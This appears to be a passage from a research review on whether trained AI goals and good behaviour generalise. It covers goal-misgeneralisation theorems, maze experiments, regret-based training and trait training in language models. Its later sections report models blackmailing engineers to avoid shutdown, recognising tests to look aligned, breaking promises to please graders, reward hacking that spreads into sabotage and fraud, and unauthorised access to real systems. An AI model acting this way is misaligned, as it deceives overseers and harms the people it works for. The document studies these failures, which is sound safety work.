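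This objection succeeds against the 90% figure. The fraction n/(n + 1) comes from counting reward functions, and it is a probability only if training gives each function the same weight. Swapping two rewards also tends to produce a contrived function. If a network represents "my operator has asked me to stop" as a feature, it will probably assign similar values to all states with that feature, but a swapped function has to make an exception for one of them. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions, which makes such exceptions less likely.

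The part of the theorem that doesn't depend on equal chances is unaffected. Every swapped function still fits the training record, so good behaviour in training can't rule out a goal that resists shutdown. Learning general features also doesn't guarantee learning the right ones. The CoinRun agent learned to head for the right-hand end, which generalised smoothly but missed the coin. Thorstad grants that current training may include too little experience of shutdown requests and catastrophic risks, and that adding more would be sensible. A model that saw few shutdown requests in training would have to extrapolate from other features of its tasks, one of which might be that finishing the job earns reward.

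The theorem also depends on a drastic change of environment. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, study small changes instead. Suppose that every policy whose return is within ε of the best possible shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. They prove that in a sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the best does so in fewer than N + 1 steps, as long as it doesn't "play dead". An agent plays dead by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave, and an arbitrarily small change to the environment can create such a state. The result is reassuring about minor updates to an environment, but the proof requires a known reward function that the agent nearly maximises, so it can't help when the learned goal is in doubt. A separate result for language models assumes no reward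 function and limits how quickly the probability of shutting down can fall as the inputs change.

### Predicting goals from the training history

If learned goals are not a random draw from the compatible ones, they may be predictable. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict them in agents that learned one or two goals in sequence. Each agent moved through 8-by-8 mazes towards an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. It earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. The researchers trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies of them on a second object, for a total of 108 agents.

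The tests put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. Some had a colour or shape that no agent had met in training. There were 276 pairs of objects, and each agent attempted every pair 100 times. Nothing in training determined how the agents should choose, so their choices could have been erratic. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent, much like a chess rating, and modelled the choice between objects A and B as

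P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

When fitted on three quarters of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often for 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Most of the agents' choices in unfamiliar mazes were therefore consistent with a single ranking.

The rankings reflected the training history. Shape usually mattered more than colour, which is consistent with earlier work on this type of image-processing network. Agents still preferred features of the first goal after the second stage, even when the second goal didn't share them. For example, an agent trained on red diamonds and then on black crosses should retain some preference for diamonds. When the two goals did share a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new one. Reversing the order of two such goals could change the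 final preferences significantly.

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts these preferences from the training history alone. It represents each agent with ten numbers, in place of the 4.8 million parameters of the real network, and simulates how training would change them. If all ten start at zero and the agent trains on object g until its preferences settle, the value of any object x is approximately

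v(x) = v(g) × sim(x, g) / sim(g, g)

where sim measures how similar two objects are to this kind of network. The researchers estimated the similarities from the data. A red ring thus gains value from training on a red cross to the extent that the network treats the two as alike. After fitting the model to agents with one stage of training, they could predict the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well, so order has a real effect but accounts for little of the overall variation.

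These results support Thorstad's view that learned goals follow general features. They are less encouraging about whether those features will be the intended ones, since the preference for shape over colour came from the network's architecture. Developers also train language models in stages. If goals persist in the same way, late training for intent might not erase an earlier goal, and an early disposition to follow intent might survive later training on narrower rewards. Brown and Young's evidence comes from one kind of network, one training algorithm and one or two stages of training in mazes, so it is too early to apply their numbers to language models.

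### Training on the situations that separate the goals

Developers can also try to remove the ambiguity. Strictly speaking, a single training level with the coin in the middle is enough, because it makes running right suboptimal. But training rarely finds an exactly optimal policy, and an agent that fails only in very rare levels can still have a high average score.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level *distinguishing* if an agent could pursue the proxy perfectly in it and still do badly by the true goal. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, 1% of training levels are distinguishing, and training ends with some policy within 0.02 (the tolerance) of the best average return. An agent that pursued the proxy everywhere would lose at most 0.01 on average, so training could produce it. The paper's first theorem shows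 that, in general, ordinary training to maximise the average return permits goal misgeneralisation if the proportion of distinguishing levels is no greater than the tolerance.

Their alternative is to minimise the worst-case *regret*, where

regret = best achievable return − the agent's return

An adversary picks the levels on which the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. If the agent ignores the coin, the adversary keeps supplying levels with the coin out of the way. The second theorem guarantees that any policy within ε of the best worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on the true goal, for any mixture of the available levels. This holds because the agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in all of them, and the best worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of zero has a regret of at most ε in every level, including the rare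 ones.

The researchers tested this in three gridworlds. In the first, a mouse looked for cheese that was usually in a corner. In the second, it looked for cheese that was usually on a dish, and in the third, it collected keys to open chests. They varied the proportion of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with further runs at 0% and 100%, and tested the trained agents on distinguishing levels. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents needed about 10% distinguishing levels to generalise correctly in the corner and chest games, and about 1% in the dish game. The researchers compared this with two regret-based methods. One stored the levels with the highest estimated regret and replayed them. The other, called ACCEL, also edited the stored levels to make similar ones. In the corner game, all the regret-based agents generalised correctly at 1%.

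ACCEL was the most reliable method when it had the exact best return for each level, which the researchers calculated with a graph algorithm. With this information, it worked in all three games at every proportion above zero. Real training usually can't calculate the best return and has to estimate it from the highest score any attempt has achieved so far. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the chest game. Agents rarely achieved a high score by luck in the distinguishing levels, so the estimated regret was too low and the adversary didn't select them. Very rare levels were also a problem, because an adversary can't replay a level it has never drawn. When there were no distinguishing levels at the start, ACCEL could succeed only if its edits could create them.

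The theorem applies even if developers don't know the proxy in advance, but they must be able to train on levels that distinguish it from the intended goal, and the reward must be reliable on those levels. The reward is reliable in CoinRun because the program records where the coin is, but it is often unreliable in training for intent because graders make mistakes. An adversary that measured regret by a grader's scores would therefore miss a grade-seeking model, which has little or no regret by that measure.

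### Testing on requirements the model has not met

Developers can measure how far a model's good behaviour extends even without knowing which goal it has learned. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) proposes a framework for this called Aligned-PAC learning. It builds on "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, a standard theory of when success on training examples extends to new examples of the same task. Aligned-PAC learning instead covers when success on the requirements used in training extends to new requirements.

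A requirement consists of a loss function that scores behaviour, a source of examples to score, and the highest acceptable average loss. For the flight-booking agent, one requirement might be to stop when the traveller cancels. The examples would be cancellations at different points in the booking, the average loss would be the proportion in which the agent still bought a ticket, and the limit might be 1%. Separate limits prevent good performance in one area from offsetting failure in another. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. Slightly better imitation on wide, empty roads can improve its average score even if it gets worse at avoiding rare hazards. With a limit for each requirement, further improvement on empty roads doesn't count once the car has met the limit there.

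To test a finished model, they measure how far its average loss exceeds the limit on each requirement, count it as zero if it doesn't, and square the result. They then compare the average over the whole family of requirements with the average over those used in training. The difference is the misalignment gap, and a large positive gap means that success in training was misleading. Suppose that developers want to estimate the gap to within ε, with a probability of at most δ that the estimate is further out. In the simplest method, they draw N fresh requirements from the family and test each on k fresh examples, where

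N = 8 ln(4/δ) / ε²  and  k = 1/ε

with both rounded up. For an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, ln(80) is about 4.382, so N is 3,506 and k is 10. The developers also need 3,506 assessments on requirements drawn from the training set, again with 10 new examples each. The total is 70,120 examples. These numbers don't depend on the size of the model or on the training method.

An error of 0.1 is fairly large when losses and limits run from 0 to 1. An average squared violation of 0.1 could mean that a tenth of the requirements fail as badly as possible, or that the model exceeds every limit by about 0.32. Reducing the error to 0.01 would take about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples. A more elaborate method needs fewer examples, but Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that, for an error of ε, every method needs at least on the order of 1/ε² fresh requirements in the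 worst case.

A pass/fail test requires far fewer examples. Suppose developers only want to know whether a model exceeds the limit by more than 0.1 on over 10% of requirements. By the paper's formulas, they can draw 60 requirements and test each on 35 examples, 2,100 in all. Such a model would have at most a 5% chance of passing all 60. However, a single failure means no certificate, and a model exactly at a limit may fail by chance.

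All of these guarantees assume that developers draw the requirements independently from a family that represents what they intend. Thousands of near-duplicates would violate this assumption, as would a large family with a systematic gap. For example, an agent that runs to the right would pass any number of CoinRun requirements that put the coin at the right-hand end. Weighting also matters, because if shutdown requests made up 5% of the family, a model could violate every one of them and stay within the 10% that the pass/fail test tolerates. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could also pass, since its losses on the test examples would not match its losses in use.

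Developers must also freeze the model before they test it. If they use the results to improve it, they need fresh requirements for the next test. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could generate the requirements, but they warn that it might share blind spots with the model under test. Their framework doesn't yet establish how many training requirements a model needs before success on them extends to the rest of the family. They describe a training procedure that gives more weight to the requirements the model is failing. Under certain assumptions, it produces a model that satisfies all the requirements used in training, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will satisfy the others.

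## How far trained good behaviour carries in language models

Researchers have tested whether good behaviour carries over by training language models to behave well on some inputs, then testing them on inputs with a different language, subject or set of incentives. Good behaviour often carries over to new subjects, but the evidence is weaker when the model has something to gain by misbehaving.

### Early results

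InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that popularised learning from human feedback, followed instructions in Spanish and instructions about programming well, although its fine-tuning data contained little of either. One interpretation was that the model already had a general concept of following instructions, and that fine-tuning had brought it out.

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, tested this interpretation on reward models. They assembled 69 pairs of datasets, tuned a model on the first dataset in each pair and tested it on the second. The model had to pick the better of two responses, so guessing would score 50%. Some models lack the knowledge to do well on the second dataset whatever they learn from the first, so the researchers also calculated

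elicitation = accuracy after tuning on the first dataset / best accuracy after tuning on the second

LLaMA-30B, an early open model from Meta, judged US history questions with 84% accuracy after tuning on Python problems. Its elicitation was 87%, so it used most of its ability.

The researchers then wrote test cases in which following the instruction conflicted with something else. In one, the instruction was to name an animal that barks without using capital letters, but the prompt also included a statement that an answer in capitals would earn $100. The reward models often preferred the answer in capitals, which most people online would probably give for the money. They also preferred accurate answers when the instruction was explicitly to give inaccurate ones. Clymer and colleagues concluded that the models had learned to favour personas that resemble internet text.

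The pattern of mistakes supports this. LLaMA-30B was right on 66% of the test examples on average, but its choices matched a much cruder rule on 70% of them. That rule was to choose whichever response was more predictable under the original model. Larger models did better on unfamiliar subjects but not, on average, on the conflict cases. Tuning on the second dataset usually brought accuracy close to 100%, so the failures were not due to lack of ability.

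This is a good reason to doubt the favourable reading of InstructGPT. A model's skill can carry over from Python to history even if the model hasn't learned to follow instructions, because in both subjects the response that follows the instruction is usually also the most natural text. But the models in the 2023 study are long out of date, and Clymer and colleagues caution that findings about reward models may not extend to models that write responses.

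### Reinforcement learning on beneficial traits

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, still regards generalisation as the fundamental challenge of alignment (essay quoted in Reece, *Alignment and distrust*, 2026). OpenAI has also published some of the most favourable evidence on it, including *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), in which Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested whether rewarding good conduct in ordinary conversations improves conduct elsewhere.

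The researchers described fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility, and had a language model write conversations that called for each trait in one of twelve domains. In one engineering example, a director wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots before visitors arrive in 50 minutes. The change needs new firmware, and most of the robots are in the middle of a job. Responses score higher if they propose a workaround, or a reversible update to a few robots on their chargers.

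Jagadeesh and colleagues then trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing. The baseline trained only on a standard mixture of reinforcement learning tasks, while for the other model, trait conversations replaced 5% of that mixture. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 outside evaluations, which covered deception, scheming, reward hacking, safety and health. Its mean gain over all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 30 gains and 3 losses were statistically significant, so chance could explain the other 20 differences. Jagadeesh and colleagues do not name the three losses, and it matters whether any of them concerned oversight.

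Two further runs tested whether the gains depended on the evaluations covering the same subjects as the training. One left out all health and science conversations, and the model still improved across ten health and mental health evaluations, some of which used criteria written by physicians. The other run used only health conversations for the 5%. That model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, with 14 significant gains, one significant loss and a mean gain of 11.3 points. On coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400, although none of the added conversations were about code.

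The health-only run is good evidence that conduct can carry over from one domain to another, but it does not show that training one trait produces others. The full training set includes a trait called constraint-honest pragmatism, which means pursuing the real goal without quietly breaking the rules. A model that learns this from medical conversations and applies it to code has generalised a trait that training rewarded. None of the runs left a trait, such as corrigibility, out of training and then tested for it.

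A model that behaves well in one kind of test seems only slightly more likely to behave well in another. The researchers compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations and found an average correlation of 0.107 between two evaluations. One common factor explained 28.2% of the variation in scores, compared with the 15.3% to 20.8% usually found when scores are randomly shuffled. The common factor is therefore real, but a model's score on a deception test is a poor guide to how it would respond to an order to stop.

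### Corrigibility and instruction-following

Of the study's measures, corrigibility is among the closest to following intent. The study describes a corrigible model as one that "remains steerable, seeks intent, accepts correction or shutdown", preserves oversight and does not protect its goals by manipulation. Trait training raised the corrigibility score from 0.264 to 0.468 out of 1, still less than half of the available marks. The test conversations were new, but the model had been trained on the trait they tested.

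On a separate instruction-following benchmark, the score rose from 0.164 to 0.176. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from -0.035 to 0.059, so the experiment detected no effect.

Another run used the same trait conversations but rewarded generic helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the traits. It produced no significant improvement on any of ten outside evaluations, whereas rewarding the traits significantly improved seven of them. The ten mostly concern honesty, health advice and compliance with OpenAI's rules, so the result is only weak evidence about whether instruction-following itself carries over. It does suggest that developers who reward a model for following instructions should not expect it to become more honest and cautious as a result.

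Refusals complicate the comparison, because the trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, against 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday chat, it refused 2.7%, against 1.5% for the baseline. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on cases where neither model refused. The table gives some of the results.

| Evaluation | Refusals, baseline | Refusals, trait-trained | Gain in score where neither refused |
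|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility (a trained trait) | 5.9% | 10.0% | +0.202 |
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 3.4% | 1.7% | +0.218 |
| Compliance with the Model Spec | 13.5% | 24.1% | +0.016 |
| Avoiding deceptive tool use | 14.5% | 30.6% | +0.072 |
| Anti-scheming | 27.3% | 37.4% | +0.002 |

The researchers report a mean gain of 0.110 over 20 evaluations under this restriction and conclude that refusals do not explain the improvement. Some of the refusals were probably correct, since several evaluations ask for things a model should decline, so the restricted figures may understate the benefit. But seven of the 20 evaluations test traits that the model was trained on. The average gain is about 0.20 on those seven and about 0.06 on the other thirteen. The clearest evidence of better behaviour on an unfamiliar task is the coding result, which depends on the measure used. A different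 analysis of impossible coding tasks recorded misbehaviour in 49.7% of the baseline's attempts and 47.3% of the trait-trained model's.

Trait training also made the model harder to steer towards harm. A prompt to act as a bad medical adviser reduced the baseline's average score on five health evaluations from 0.395 to 0.144, but reduced the trait-trained model's only from 0.455 to about 0.336. Both models responded about equally to a prompt that encouraged careful advice. Most developers would welcome this resistance to harmful instructions, but the same resistance would make a model with the wrong traits harder to correct. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore warn against locking in undesirable personas.

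### Training on documents about AI behaviour

Developers can also try to influence a model earlier, by training it on text about how AI systems behave. The internet text that models learn from includes many stories of AI turning on people, and these might shape how a model behaves. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a largely negative result from an attempt to use this effect.

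The researchers made three versions of a pre-trained model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. They trained the first on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens, or fragments of words) in which an AI faces a choice and behaves well, the second on 230,000 documents in which the AI behaves badly, and the third on neither set. The documents were invented news articles, lectures, film plots and the like. The researchers then gave all three versions the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training, which might have masked the effect of the documents.

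The effect was weaker on tests less closely related to the documents. On the multiple-choice questions that the documents were based on, the three versions ranked as expected, with the one trained on good examples first and the one trained on bad examples last. The differences were smaller on similar questions from a textbook on AI safety.

In the chat evaluations, the versions trained on good and bad examples scored similarly on all but two tests. The version trained on good examples was less likely to blackmail someone who threatened to replace it, but the version trained on bad examples did better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. Both matched or beat the version trained on neither set. The researchers suggest that training on either set made alignment a more prominent topic for the model.

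In the agentic evaluations, where models worked through tasks and could break rules or cheat, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly. The version trained on good examples did best of the three on a test of whether models falsify logs and worst on one that involved verifying long documents.

OpenAI describes the experiments as preliminary. They used one collection of fictional scenarios, one model size and perhaps too few documents. The result is still a useful warning about multiple-choice tests, because a researcher who ran only those would have concluded that the documents worked.

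### Teaching the reasons for good behaviour

Anthropic had more success with a wider range of material. Its Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that the safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat without tools, and that the models' good behaviour in chat had not carried over to acting on their own. When a model with access to email faced a dilemma, it tended to treat the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and act as an AI in such a story might.

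To reduce misbehaviour, the researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI declined to pursue its goal by unethical means. The transcripts closely resembled the three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime, but the average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

They then changed the responses by generating new transcripts with prompt instructions that encouraged openness and respect for rules. They removed these instructions before training. The model still declined in every transcript, but it now tended to explain its values when declining. Training on these transcripts reduced the rate to about 3%, and training on a larger set reduced it to about 1%.

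Training on about 3 million tokens of ethical advice gave the same improvement as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test. In the advice dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the model for advice, so the model has nothing at stake and no tools to misuse. The advice-trained model also did better on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misconduct. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, so the quality of the explanations evidently mattered more than the presence of good advice.

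In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving admirably reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though few of the stories resembled the blackmail test. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The two experiments differed in several ways, which may explain why this result appears to contradict OpenAI's. OpenAI's documents described assorted fictional AIs, while many of Anthropic's described Claude and explained its principles. After training on the documents, OpenAI trained its model in reasoning, with no safety training. Anthropic instead used ordinary chat examples and then reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, which encourages behaviour similar to what the documents encourage.

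The later training may be the important difference. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification before fine-tuning them on examples of good behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if the earlier documents discussed different specifications. The documents may mainly affect how a model interprets the examples it sees later, and OpenAI's models saw no later examples of good conduct. This reading of the two results is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it by using one company's documents in the other's training.

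### Why training can help and still generalise poorly

In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Jack Lindsey gave a much less hopeful account from inside the same company in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

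Both accounts can be accurate. Kutasov and colleagues reported the methods that worked best after trying many that did not, and their failures fit Lindsey's description. Training on dilemmas similar to the tests improved test results but did not reduce misconduct in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 also sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so some of its good behaviour was tied to the Claude character.

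An improvement can also be broad and still leave a high rate of failure. In one of OpenAI's tests of deceptive tool use, trait training reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 91.3% to 67.8%. The drop shows substantial transfer, but the trained model still misbehaved too often for a developer to trust it.

Later training may also undo the gains. Kutasov and colleagues ran their reinforcement learning in environments that rewarded harmless behaviour, and they do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where cheating is rewarded. More recently, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods against ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not optimised for, in longer simulated conversations and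 on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers. But Anthropic notes that the study did not test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model would go through.

Events outside these experiments give Lindsey's view some support. By May 2026 Anthropic had applied the techniques from *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Opus 4.5. That summer, Claude models in cybersecurity tests gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, and Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet in a fourth. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to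 do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The second problem is close to the failure that training for intent should prevent.

Other developers' models have similar problems. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* presented four case studies in which models from several companies sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels meant for monitoring AI, or coached whistleblowers. Cases like these show that failures persist, but they don't measure how common failures are, so we can't use them to determine whether training has made failures rarer.

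### Tests, realism and motive

A model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment in Anthropic's evaluations because it realised when it was being tested. Sonnet 4.5 was one of only two production models that Anthropic had trained on dilemmas resembling its tests. That training may have taught the model what a test looks like, though the timing alone does not prove it. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky either way, because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

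In the trait study, OpenAI tried to check whether the gains came from the model recognising that it was being tested. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations used material from real ChatGPT traffic, which should look less like a test. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of these, so test recognition is unlikely to explain the whole effect. However, the mean gain on the sixteen was 3.6 points, which implies a mean of about 11.5 points on the other 37. The gap may be because the model behaved especially well when it recognised an artificial scenario, or because real conversations offered less room for improvement, and the comparison cannot separate these explanations.

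Even a perfectly realistic evaluation may resemble the training in ways that matter. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that their truthfulness conversations, a coding test and a deception test could all draw on one tendency towards honesty. They see this as part of their hypothesis, which is reasonable, because it would be very useful if training could reach a few general tendencies. But it means that the 53 evaluations are not independent trials. They are also not a random sample of what developers care about, which the guarantees of Aligned-PAC learning would require.

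Inferring motive is harder still. A grade-seeking model, or one imitating a conscientious character, would also do well in most of the outside evaluations, because they reward much the same behaviour as training did. Højmark and colleagues compared what models do when the grader and another authority call for different behaviour, but the trait study has no such comparison. Anthropic's results on explaining values are similarly limited because the explanations in the training data were written for the user, and a model can learn to produce them without acting on them elsewhere.

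The trait study offers some evidence against concealment. OpenAI had another model check the full transcripts for misconduct, and that model detected it at least as well after trait training as before. On the anti-scheming test, a combined measure of correct alarms and correct clearances rose from 0.740 to 0.907. If the trained model had learned to hide its misconduct, the measure would probably have fallen. This check will become less useful if models put less of their thinking into words. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

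All of these tests are also limited because misbehaving in them achieves nothing. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) distinguishes safe inputs from dangerous ones, where a model could succeed in going rogue. Developers can measure instruction-following on safe inputs repeatedly, but they cannot responsibly give a model a real chance to escape to see whether it takes it. They have to extrapolate from its behaviour on safe inputs, which would not expose a model like Ngo's obedient agent.

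The evaluation organisation METR reached a similarly cautious view in its outside review of Anthropic's evidence, *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It judged the report far from sufficient to rule out misalignment with confidence, and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR believed that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

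## When rewards and instructions conflict

Researchers can distinguish a model that follows intent from one that seeks reward only when the instruction and the reward favour different actions. Such cases are hard to set up. If the prompt simply states that the grader wants something odd, a capable model may recognise a test and do what it thinks the testers hope to see. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. GPT-5.5 was told that users and a grader wanted different things, took this for a test, and wrote the code the way the users wanted. Partly for this reason, they change a model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on invented documents, as in their coding-style experiments.

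They used the same method on a harder choice, in which the model has explicitly promised a supervisor to be honest and can complete its coding task only by breaking that promise. They gave one copy of the model documents in which the grader rewards task completion and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and gave the other copy documents in which these preferences are reversed. A late checkpoint from the o3 training run without safety training broke its promise 87% of the time with the first set of documents and 9% with the second. For an early checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during the run.

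A model that followed the leadership's wishes would have shown the opposite pattern, and one that valued honesty would have kept its promise in both cases. The late checkpoint sided with the grader each time. Before reading any documents, it broke the promise about as often as it did after reading that completion was rewarded, which suggests that it already expected graders to reward completion. The experiment can't determine why the model cares about the grader, because the results would look the same whether it wanted approval for its own sake or wanted to avoid modification. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input. The same model might try to please the user in ordinary chat and reason about graders on tasks that resemble its training.

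### Cheating that spreads

Reward hacking in training is a worry because a model might learn something broader than a few tricks for passing faulty tests. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow bad behaviour leads to misconduct in unrelated situations. Researchers can produce this deliberately by fine-tuning a model on insecure code or bad medical advice.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that reinforcement learning on realistic tasks can cause emergent misalignment. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic used to train its own models. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as attempting sabotage and cooperating with malicious people.

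IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that safety training with ordinary chat prompts then produced good behaviour in chat evaluations, but the misalignment persisted on agentic tasks. The newspaper concludes that the model had learned to behave when it sensed it was being watched. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that the safety training covered only chat and its effects did not carry over to agentic work. Kutasov and colleagues found that good behaviour in chat had not carried over in Claude 4 models either. If so, more varied safety training should help, and it was one of three remedies that worked. The others were inoculation prompting and preventing the model from cheating in the first place.

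Reward-seeking alone doesn't easily explain the spread of misconduct, because sabotage doesn't help a model pass tests. But training a model to cheat does seem to strengthen reward-seeking too. Højmark and colleagues applied their measure to a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that other researchers had trained to reward-hack. Changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Even the unmodified model was therefore fairly sensitive to graders, though it hadn't been deliberately trained to cheat.

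Cheating can spread among agents without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents worked in teams and could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheating submission accepted, 94% also cheated.

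Vaid then gave agents a new problem and an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. These responses to rejection count against the charitable interpretation that the agents were still trying to work out what their operator wanted. Accepting a cheat is some evidence that the operator doesn't mind, but an agent looking for such evidence should have treated a rejection as a reason to stop. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A developer who tests agents one at a time could therefore badly underestimate how often they cheat in a team.

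### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting removes the conflict by permitting or requesting the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt. Developers remove this text from the prompt when they deploy the model and hope the model stops behaving that way.

In the Anthropic experiments, telling the model that reward hacking was acceptable removed almost all of the blatant misalignment. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic already uses the technique to train Claude. The method also works when a model learns from written examples instead of by trial and error. In one experiment, half of the examples were correct programs and half were reward hacks, and every prompt encouraged hacking. The model wrote better code after this training than before it.

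However, a blanket permission doesn't always work. In another experiment, half of the examples paired an unusual trigger in the prompt with insecure code, and the other half contained secure code. A training prompt that described the model as malicious only when the trigger appeared was highly effective. A prompt that just called the model malicious was much less effective, presumably because it was true of only half the data. It is unclear why a mismatched prompt did so well in the first experiment and so badly in the second.

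Researchers have proposed two explanations for why inoculation works. The first is that it preserves obedience. On this account, a model that earns reward by cheating against its instructions learns to disregard instructions on other tasks too. Giving the model permission to cheat prevents this, because it can then earn the reward without disobeying.

The second explanation is that training changes which character the model imitates. Pretraining text includes a recognisable sort of AI that cheats on tests and misbehaves in other ways. Each training example in which a cheat follows an ordinary prompt makes the model more like that character. An inoculation prompt already makes the model behave at least as badly as the examples, so training doesn't have to push it further in that direction.

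One of the researchers who developed the technique started with the obedience explanation and now thinks the second explanation accounts for most of the effect. Part of the evidence is an experiment that trained a model on correct programs under a prompt asking for bad ones. If obedience were the main factor, this training should do harm, because it teaches the model to ignore part of its instructions. Yet it caused no significant loss of performance, and a preliminary run on a standard instruction-following benchmark showed no difference between models trained with and without the prompt. This doesn't rule out the obedience explanation, because the model still wrote the function the prompt described and may have learned to ignore only the one strange sentence.

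Which explanation is right affects what kind of prompt developers can use. If inoculation preserves obedience, they could write one general permission, such as "get a high reward by any means you can find", and use it with every faulty grader, including those whose faults they haven't discovered. If it works by keeping the model away from a bad character, the prompt probably has to draw out the particular bad behaviour, so developers have to know about it beforehand. So far, specific prompts have worked better than general ones. That favours the second explanation, though the models in these experiments may have been too weak to work out what a general permission allowed.

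Højmark and colleagues add that inoculation only partly solves the problem and can still lead to undesirable generalisation.

### The effect of changing the prompt

Inoculation experiments have a confound because they train a model with one prompt and test it with another. A model trained under a fixed prompt may learn to show a trait mainly when that prompt is present, regardless of the prompt's content, so changing the prompt can itself hide the trait.

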